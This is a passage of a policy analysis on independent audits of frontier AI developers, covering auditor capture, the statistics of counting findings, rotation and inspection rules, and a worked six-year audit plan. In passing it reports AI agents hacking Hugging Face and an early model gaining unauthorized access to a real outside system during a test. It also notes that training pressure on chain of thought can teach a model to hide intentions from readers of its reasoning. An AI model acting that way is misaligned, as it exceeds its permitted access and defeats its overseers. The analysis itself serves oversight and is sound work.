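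METR has also worked for or with OpenAI repeatedly, but on a different kind of task each time. In 2025 it evaluated GPT-5 and asked OpenAI to confirm a checklist of assumptions about the model. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot that examined a one-month period at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. METR stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where noted in the report. In August 2026, METR published a brief investigation of how OpenAI's agents had behaved when they hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Because these tasks were so different, comparing them cannot show whether METR has become easier or harder on OpenAI.

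### Six signs and their innocent explanations

Each of the following changes could be a sign of capture, but each also occurs in honest audits.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | Record that would help to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Findings become milder between draft and final report | The developer supplied missing evidence or fixed the problem | Both versions, with a reason for each change |
| The scope narrows | The auditor is concentrating on the riskiest systems | The original plan, and who asked for each cut |
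| The auditor relies more on managers' statements | Only the developer holds the information | A list of key claims the auditor confirmed for itself |
| The audit takes fewer hours | The auditor has learned the company or automated routine work | Hours spent on each system, especially new ones |
| The auditor reuses last year's tests | Repeating a test makes years comparable | Whether the developer knew the tests in advance |
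| The audit misses an incident | Nobody at the developer knew about it either | What the auditor asked for, and what it received |

METR's first review shows why the drafts matter. An earlier version listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version listed 9 and 3. Between the two versions, Anthropic changed its report in response to many of the points, and some of the issues in the published version were new. Someone who saw only the totals might wrongly conclude that Anthropic had talked METR out of half its criticism.

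One of these exchanges corrected a mistake. Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Such pressure can teach a model to hide bad intentions from anyone who reads its reasoning. When METR asked for more detail, Anthropic looked again and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. It then revised parts of the report, which a rule against changing drafts would have prevented.

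In March and May 2026, METR published two versions of its review, one for the report as first submitted and one for the corrected report, with an appendix on the differences. It recommended that readers of the May review use the original. Other auditors could easily publish both versions too. If an auditor publishes only a final version, a developer that submits a careless report and fixes whatever the auditor notices will look as reliable as one that got everything right the first time. Readers also won't see where the auditor backed down.

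The scope of METR's reviews has narrowed in one respect. In 2025, Anthropic asked METR to judge whether its redactions were justified, whether they struck a reasonable balance with the public interest, and whether they affected METR's disagreements. The updated version of METR's May 2026 review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that Anthropic's argument relied substantially on non-public evidence, but METR did not review whether leaving that evidence out was appropriate. METR may have preferred to spend its time on the argument itself, but readers lost an outside opinion on a question they could not answer themselves. A regulator should therefore compare the questions in each report with those from the year before and ask about any that have disappeared.

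AI auditors find it hard to avoid relying on managers' statements. In 2025, METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into newer models. It also planned to check the company's checklist answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them, but it had interviewed only one by the time it published. That employee's beliefs were broadly consistent with the answers, which is only a little reassurance. METR disclosed the number of interviews, so readers could judge how much they showed, whereas PwC's readers in 2017 could not see how much of its opinion rested on the managers' assertion.

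The number of hours an auditor spends is easy to count but can be misleading, and none of these three series includes it. Suppose an auditor spends 2,000 hours on its first audit of a developer and 1,400 on its fifth. If it spent 600 of the first year's hours learning how the company works, it may be examining the developer just as closely as before. But if the developer had two frontier models in the first year and four in the fifth, the time spent on each has fallen from 700 hours to 350. The totals also don't show whether the auditor saved that time by having AI read the records or by no longer reading them.

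An auditor needs to reuse its tests to tell whether a developer has improved. But a developer can prepare for tests it knows, and old tests may not cover what its new models can do. An auditor could keep a fixed set of tests for comparison, add new ones each year, and report the results for each set separately. If a developer did well on the old tests and badly on the new ones, readers would have reason to doubt the old tests.

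A missed incident may not reflect on the auditor at all, even though it looks like the most damning of the six signs. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorized access to a real outside system during a cybersecurity test. A misconfiguration had connected the model to the internet, although its instructions described a simulation. METR reviewed the sabotage risk of the same model in March, but it could hardly have reported the incident then, because Anthropic itself did not discover it until August. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed it.

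Anthropic found the incident while assembling transcripts to share with METR, so the outside review helped expose a problem before METR had read anything. METR's list of findings would not reflect this contribution. An auditor could do better next time by asking how the developer searches for incidents and which records the search leaves out, as well as which incidents it has found. After the discovery, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases of similar or greater severity.

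### Why counting findings is not enough

There are too few frontier AI developers for a regulator to avoid these judgements by tracking how often an auditor reports a serious problem. If the rate fell as tenure grew, the auditor would seem to be losing its independence, but the trend would take too long to detect to be useful.

Suppose auditors report at least one serious finding in 40% of their early audits and in 20% of their later ones. A regulator wants an 80% chance of detecting a drop this large (the "power" of the test), and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if the rate has not changed. The standard formula for the number of audits needed in each group is

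n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is 0.40, p₂ is 0.20 and p̄ is their average, 0.30. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The result is about 81 early audits and 81 later ones. With five developers each audited once a year, 162 audits would take more than 32 years. If the first took place in 2028, the last would take place in 2060. Detecting a smaller drop, from 40% to 30%, would take about 356 audits in each group, or 142 years.

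After ten years, the regulator would have 25 audits from the first half of the period and 25 from the second. If the rate had halved from 40% to 20%, the regulator would have only about a one in three chance of detecting the change. For an 80% chance, the rate would have to fall to about 7%. These figures are optimistic because they are calculated as if every audit were statistically independent. A problem that a developer leaves unfixed may appear in several reports in a row, and each repeat adds little new information.

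A short series of audits can also raise false suspicions. If every audit has a 40% chance of a serious finding and nothing changes over time, a developer still has a 22% chance of three reports in a row without one. Among five developers audited annually, there is a 70% chance that at least one will have such a run in any given three years. A regulator that treated three clean reports as a warning would usually be investigating a run that happened by chance.

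Even with more data, a real drop in the number of findings may have little to do with the auditor's familiarity with the developer, as in the factory audits described earlier. Capture can also raise the count. An auditor under the developer's influence might report 12 trivial problems and leave out the one that would have delayed a release, while an honest auditor might report only that one.

Following each finding from one audit to the next is more informative than counting findings. Every report could list the previous year's serious findings and explain why the auditor closed each one, with new records or test results if the developer fixed the problem. If an auditor dropped a serious criticism without such an explanation, a regulator would have a specific case to investigate in the first year and could use a re-audit to check whether the criticism had been right.

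## A worked example: six years of audits of one AI developer

The rules on appointment, tenure, inspection and penalties affect one another, which is easiest to see in a single case. The AI developer in this example is invented, and its figures are illustrative. It has an audit under the Illinois act every year from 2028 to 2033.

The developer promises in its framework that a committee will read the results of a biological-weapons test before a model is released. The auditor discovers that the developer released a model a week before the results arrived. The developer wants the auditor to leave this out of the report, but it is a serious finding even if the model turns out to be harmless, because the Illinois audit checks whether a company follows its own framework.

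The auditor earns $0.136m a year more from this client than its staff could earn elsewhere, which is worth $1.36m in total (V) if the developer could keep rehiring the auditor indefinitely. The auditor is sure it will lose the client if it reports the finding, so p is 1. If it stays silent, there is a 5% chance that somebody exposes the omission. Exposure would cost it $10m, including lost profit from other clients, so the expected cost of silence is $0.5m.

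A p of 1 is a harsh assumption. With unlimited renewals, staying silent would no longer be profitable if an adverse report raised the chance of dismissal by less than about 37 percentage points. Most platforms audited under the EU's Digital Services Act kept auditors that had given them a negative overall opinion. But X replaced its auditor after unusually pointed criticism, and a finding that might delay a profitable AI release is more like X's case.

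### What each rule changes

| Rule | Profit at stake | Expected cost of silence | Does silence pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly renewal without limit | $1.36m | $0.50m | Yes |
| Six-year limit, after the 2028 audit (five renewals left) | $0.52m | $0.50m | Barely |
| Six-year limit, after the 2029 audit (four left) | $0.43m | $0.50m | No |
| Six-year limit, after the 2032 audit (one left) | $0.12m | $0.50m | No |
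| No limit, but inspection raises exposure to 20% | $1.36m | $2.00m | No |
| A regulator appoints the auditor | $0 | $0.50m | No, unless the developer can restrict access |

The six-year limit seems to work almost immediately, but only because the table holds the yearly quasi-rent at $0.136m. An auditor that can stay for only six years has to recover its start-up costs from five renewals, so bidders would demand a higher fee in later years. At a 10% discount rate, $1 a year for five years is worth $3.79 today, and the earlier bidding equation becomes

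(P − A) × (1 + 3.79) = K + S

With K + S at $1.5m, the quasi-rent rises to about $0.31m a year. The auditor has $1.19m at stake after its first audit and still has $0.54m at stake after its fourth. It would profit from staying silent until 2032, so a term limit alone may protect only the last two of the six audits.

Inspection works from the start because it doesn't depend on how many renewals remain. It would work with any chance of exposure above 13.6%, and the re-audit program described earlier would raise that chance from 5% to about 19%.

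If a regulator appoints the auditor, the remaining weakness is that the developer controls access. Suppose the regulator pays a fixed fee and the developer responds to criticism by delaying documents and interviews. If the delays add more than $0.13m a year to the auditor's costs over the next five audits, which is less than 7% of the $2.0m cost of a yearly audit, the auditor loses more than $0.5m by reporting and is again better off financially staying silent. If there is inspection as well, the developer would have to add about $0.53m a year to have the same effect, which would be much harder to pass off as ordinary delay.

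### Three changes to the assumptions

The next table shows the profit at stake and the expected cost of silence, in millions of dollars. The auditor gains by staying silent wherever the profit is larger than the expected cost. The yearly quasi-rent is again the same with and without a term limit.

| Rule | Consulting earns $3m a year | Auditor can lose only $2m | Start-up cost is $3m, not $1m |
|---|---|---|---|
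| No limit | 31.4 v 0.5 | 1.36 v 0.10 | 3.18 v 0.50 |
| Six-year limit, five renewals left | 11.9 v 0.5 | 0.52 v 0.10 | 1.21 v 0.50 |
| Six-year limit, one renewal left | 2.9 v 0.5 | 0.12 v 0.10 | 0.29 v 0.50 |
| No limit, with inspection | 31.4 v 2.0 | 1.36 v 0.40 | 3.18 v 2.00 |
| Inspection and six-year limit, five left | 11.9 v 2.0 | 0.52 v 0.40 | 1.21 v 2.00 |
| A regulator appoints | 30.0 v 0.5 | 0 v 0.10 | 0 v 0.50 |

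None of the rules in the table works if the auditor also sells consulting to the developer. Even an auditor appointed by a regulator would have $30m to lose if the developer could cancel the consulting contract. Inspection would deter the auditor from staying silent only if exposure cost it more than $150m. The figures for the six-year limit assume that the consulting ends when the audits do. If the developer could keep buying advice afterwards, the limit would achieve even less. A ban on consulting has to come before the other rules, and it should continue for some time after the last audit.

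An auditor with only $2m to lose is hard to deter with financial penalties. If the developer controls renewal without limit, deterring the auditor would require a 68% chance of exposure, which no affordable program of re-audits could achieve. Taking the power of appointment away from the developer, which reduces what the auditor gains from silence, is better than raising a fine the auditor could never pay.

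With a higher start-up cost, inspection alone is not enough, but inspection combined with a term limit still works at these figures. The combination is less reliable if fees adjust as bidders recover their costs, because the auditor would then have $2.77m at stake after the first audit and would profit from staying silent until 2029. Each change of firm would also cost $3.5m instead of $1.5m, so rotation is both most expensive and least effective early on in this case.

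### How the rules affect one another

Liability deters more when inspection makes exposure more likely. If the chance of exposure stays at 5%, doubling the cost of exposure to $20m raises the expected cost of silence to $1.0m, still less than the $1.36m at stake. Deterring the omission through penalties alone would take about $27m. If inspection raised the chance of exposure to 20%, the original $10m would be enough, because the expected cost of silence would be $2m.

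Rotation reduces what an auditor will spend on learning about the developer. Suppose the auditor could spend $0.3m on software that organizes the developer's release records and saves $0.1m in every later audit. With unlimited renewals, the savings are worth $1.0m. Under a six-year limit, they are worth $0.38m if the auditor builds the software after the first audit, but only $0.25m after the third. That is less than the software costs, so from then on the auditor would not build it, even though the next firm could also have used the organized records.

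The effect of a term limit also depends on who controls reappointment. *Does Mandatory Rotation Enhance Auditor Independence?* (Summer, 1998) models auditors who report on whether a client is a risky borrower. Some always tell the truth, while others weigh the costs and benefits. If an engagement lasts two periods, a calculating auditor sometimes tells the truth in the first, because if lenders catch it lying, the client has to replace it and it loses its future profit. If the engagement lasts only one period, a calculating auditor always reports that a risky client is safe.

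This seems to contradict the case for rotation, but both results follow from the same condition once exposure also costs the auditor this client. An auditor that reports the finding keeps the client with probability 1 − p, and one that stays silent keeps it with probability 1 − d. Silence then pays when

(p − d) × V > d × (L + C)

For the invented developer, p is 1 and d is 5%, so the left side is $1.30m instead of $1.36m, which is a small change. If a regulator instead appoints the auditor and removes only auditors that hide findings, p is zero, the left side is negative, and a larger V gives the auditor more reason to be honest. With a 20% chance of exposure, an auditor that stays silent gains nothing and expects to lose $2.27m. A term limit therefore helps most where the developer controls renewal. Where a vigilant regulator controls it, a limit removes part of the penalty for dishonesty,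 and the reason to have one is that auditors grow too familiar with the developer, not that they have a financial incentive to hide findings.

Rotation also makes exposure more likely, because a new firm will examine the same company. If the new firm had a 60% chance of finding and reporting an omission, the total chance of exposure would rise from 5% to 62%, assuming the evidence still existed when that firm arrived. With only two or three firms, though, each could predict which would come next, and if they tolerated each other's omissions, the chance of exposure would fall back to 5%.

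Bleibtreu and Stefani, in *The Effects of Mandatory Auditor Rotation on Low Balling Behavior*, identify another problem with predictable rotation. In their model, patient audit firms wait for their competitors' terms to run out instead of bidding low to regain a client quickly, and audit quality falls. If firms are impatient and learning about a client is expensive, rotation reduces their profits, and fewer firms survive. Rotation could therefore reduce the number of AI auditors, even if a regulator introduced it to attract more.

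### A plan from 2027 to 2033

This plan assumes that at least six firms are qualified and that Illinois is willing to amend its act.

| Year | Choice | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | May the auditor sell the developer other services? | No, and not for a year after its last audit |
| 2028, first audit | Is a normal budget enough? | No, pay for extra time to learn the company's systems |
| 2029, second audit | Who should control the appointment? | A regulator, which keeps the present firm until 2033 unless it commits misconduct |
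| 2030, third audit | Can penalties work without inspection? | No, start repeating a randomly chosen part of each audit |
| 2031, fourth audit | Replace the firm or its lead auditor? | Replace the lead auditor |
| 2032, fifth audit | Should the firm be able to bid again? | No, choose its successor now |
| 2033, sixth audit | Are the old firm's files a sufficient handover? | No, have both firms examine one release decision separately |

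The first decision comes in 2027 because the auditor may start work well before the first compulsory audit. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before the law requires one. The six companies in the White House accord have voluntarily agreed to hire auditors even sooner. According to Stan, they also aim to have an independent board committee meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance. Such a committee could hire the auditor until the law changes. If the auditor starts in 2027, its tenure should count from then, so the 2033 audit would fall in its seventh year with the company.

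The plan takes the choice of auditor away from the developer in 2029 because of the act's timetable. The text published by the Illinois General Assembly requires the state's emergency management agency to report by 1 January 2029, and every year after that, with any changes it recommends to the act. By then, the agency should have seen how the first audits went. It already charges large developers for the cost of administering the act, so an amendment could fund inspections the same way. If lawmakers refused to make the change, the developer would keep choosing its auditor every year, but inspection from 2030 would still be enough to make silence unprofitable in the basic example.

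The lead auditor leaves after the third audit, about when the harm from familiarity is likely to start outweighing the benefit of further learning. The act requires each report to list the people involved in the audit, so the agency could count each person's years as well as the firm's. Otherwise, team members who have been there from the start could carry on unnoticed under a new leader. The new lead should also have the most important checks repeated with a different company's AI model.

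By 2032, the present firm has little reason to build up knowledge it will use only once more, so the regulator should pay it separately to organize its records. Naming the successor a year early gives the new firm's staff time to obtain clearance and end any business that would disqualify them. In 2033, the successor should finish its own examination of the release decision before it opens the old firm's files. The inspector could then investigate any difference between the two sets of findings while the people who did the original work are still available.

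### If only three auditors are qualified

Illinois may not have six qualified firms by 2033. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that organizations dedicated to evaluating AI safety had only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI. Demand could also grow faster than supply. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) describes a Massachusetts bill that would supplement a yearly audit with an independent evaluation of catastrophic risks about every four months. Over six years, a developer would undergo about 18 evaluations as well as six audits.

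With three firms, a forced change could leave the developer with a single candidate if one of the other two was ineligible or too busy. The three would also have different strengths. In *Competition in the Audit Market*, Gerakos and Syverson (2015) treat the services of the four largest accounting firms as different products when they estimate what rotation would cost clients. An AI developer forced to replace a firm that is good at testing for biological risks with one that knows mainly cybersecurity would similarly lose useful expertise, and start-up costs don't include that loss.

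The alternative plan therefore keeps the same firm for all six years and changes the lead auditor after the third year. The regulator still takes over the appointment in 2029, and it bars at least one of the other two firms from doing any business with the developer, so a replacement is always available. A small government team, instead of a rival firm, repeats parts of the audit. Irwin reports that two members of Congress, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, are working on a bill under which the government would do some of the work itself until there are enough private verifiers.

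This plan gives up some fresh scrutiny. Gipper and colleagues found that changes of audit firm were more disruptive than compulsory changes of partner, but also more likely to affect audit quality. *Costs of mandatory periodic audit partner rotation* reports higher fees and later audit reports just after a change of partner, especially outside the four largest firms. Gipper and colleagues, however, found that clients of large firms paid less in a new partner's first year. AI auditors are small, so the regulator should expect the higher cost and have the new lead shadow the old one during 2030.

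To find enough staff, an audit firm may need people who recently worked for the developer. Brundage and colleagues suggest using them as subcontractors with a narrow technical task instead of as lead auditors. For example, one of them could explain how the developer's training logs work, while someone else decided whether the logs showed a violation.

In 2033, the regulator would invite bids from all three firms, including the present one. *Audit Retendering and Mandatory Auditor Rotation* (2019) uses an auction model to compare this arrangement, called re-tendering, with compulsory rotation. Investors learn more from audit reports under re-tendering, because they also learn something from whether the client keeps its auditor. But the present auditor knows more than its rivals and can therefore charge more. For an AI audit, the regulator should judge the bids and give weight to what inspectors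 found. If the developer judged them, the auditor would have most reason to be lenient in 2032 and 2033, just before the decision. Once five or six firms are qualified, the regulator could switch to the main plan and require a new firm.

### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation assumes that an auditor either reports a finding or hides it to keep a client. Many auditors would report the early release of the model even if it cost them $1.36m. Others might negotiate milder wording, which is harder to expose than an omission and may bring the same reward. The calculation also treats the audit firm as one person. A lead auditor who hopes to work for the developer could have far more at stake than the firm, regardless of who appoints the firm or how many renewals remain.

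The most serious omission is unconscious bias. An auditor in its fifth year might see that the developer released the model a week before the test results came in, and sincerely conclude that the committee had known roughly what the results would be. It would not think it was hiding anything, so a $10m penalty and a 20% chance of exposure would not deter it. In the earlier forecast, the share of findings that an auditor reports falls from 90% in the first audit to 77% in the sixth. If sincere misjudgement causes that decline, penalties that make silence unprofitable will not stop it.

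Rotation may not cure this bias and could make it worse. The CFO's *Mandatory audit rotation big threat to scepticism, say academics* describes research which found that auditors prefer cheap, easy audits when they think managers are unlikely to report aggressively. According to this research, rotation could make audit failures more likely by making auditors less vigilant, which they would seldom notice in themselves. A new firm that began with a good opinion of the developer might therefore check less than the regulator expected.

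Deciding in advance what would count as a violation offers more protection. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors record their questions, measures and criteria before they know the results. For the invented developer, the auditor could write in January that any release before the committee has the complete test results is a material deviation, whatever the committee expected them to show. The auditor could still change its mind in June, but it would have to explain why in writing, and an inspector could compare the explanation with the original rule.
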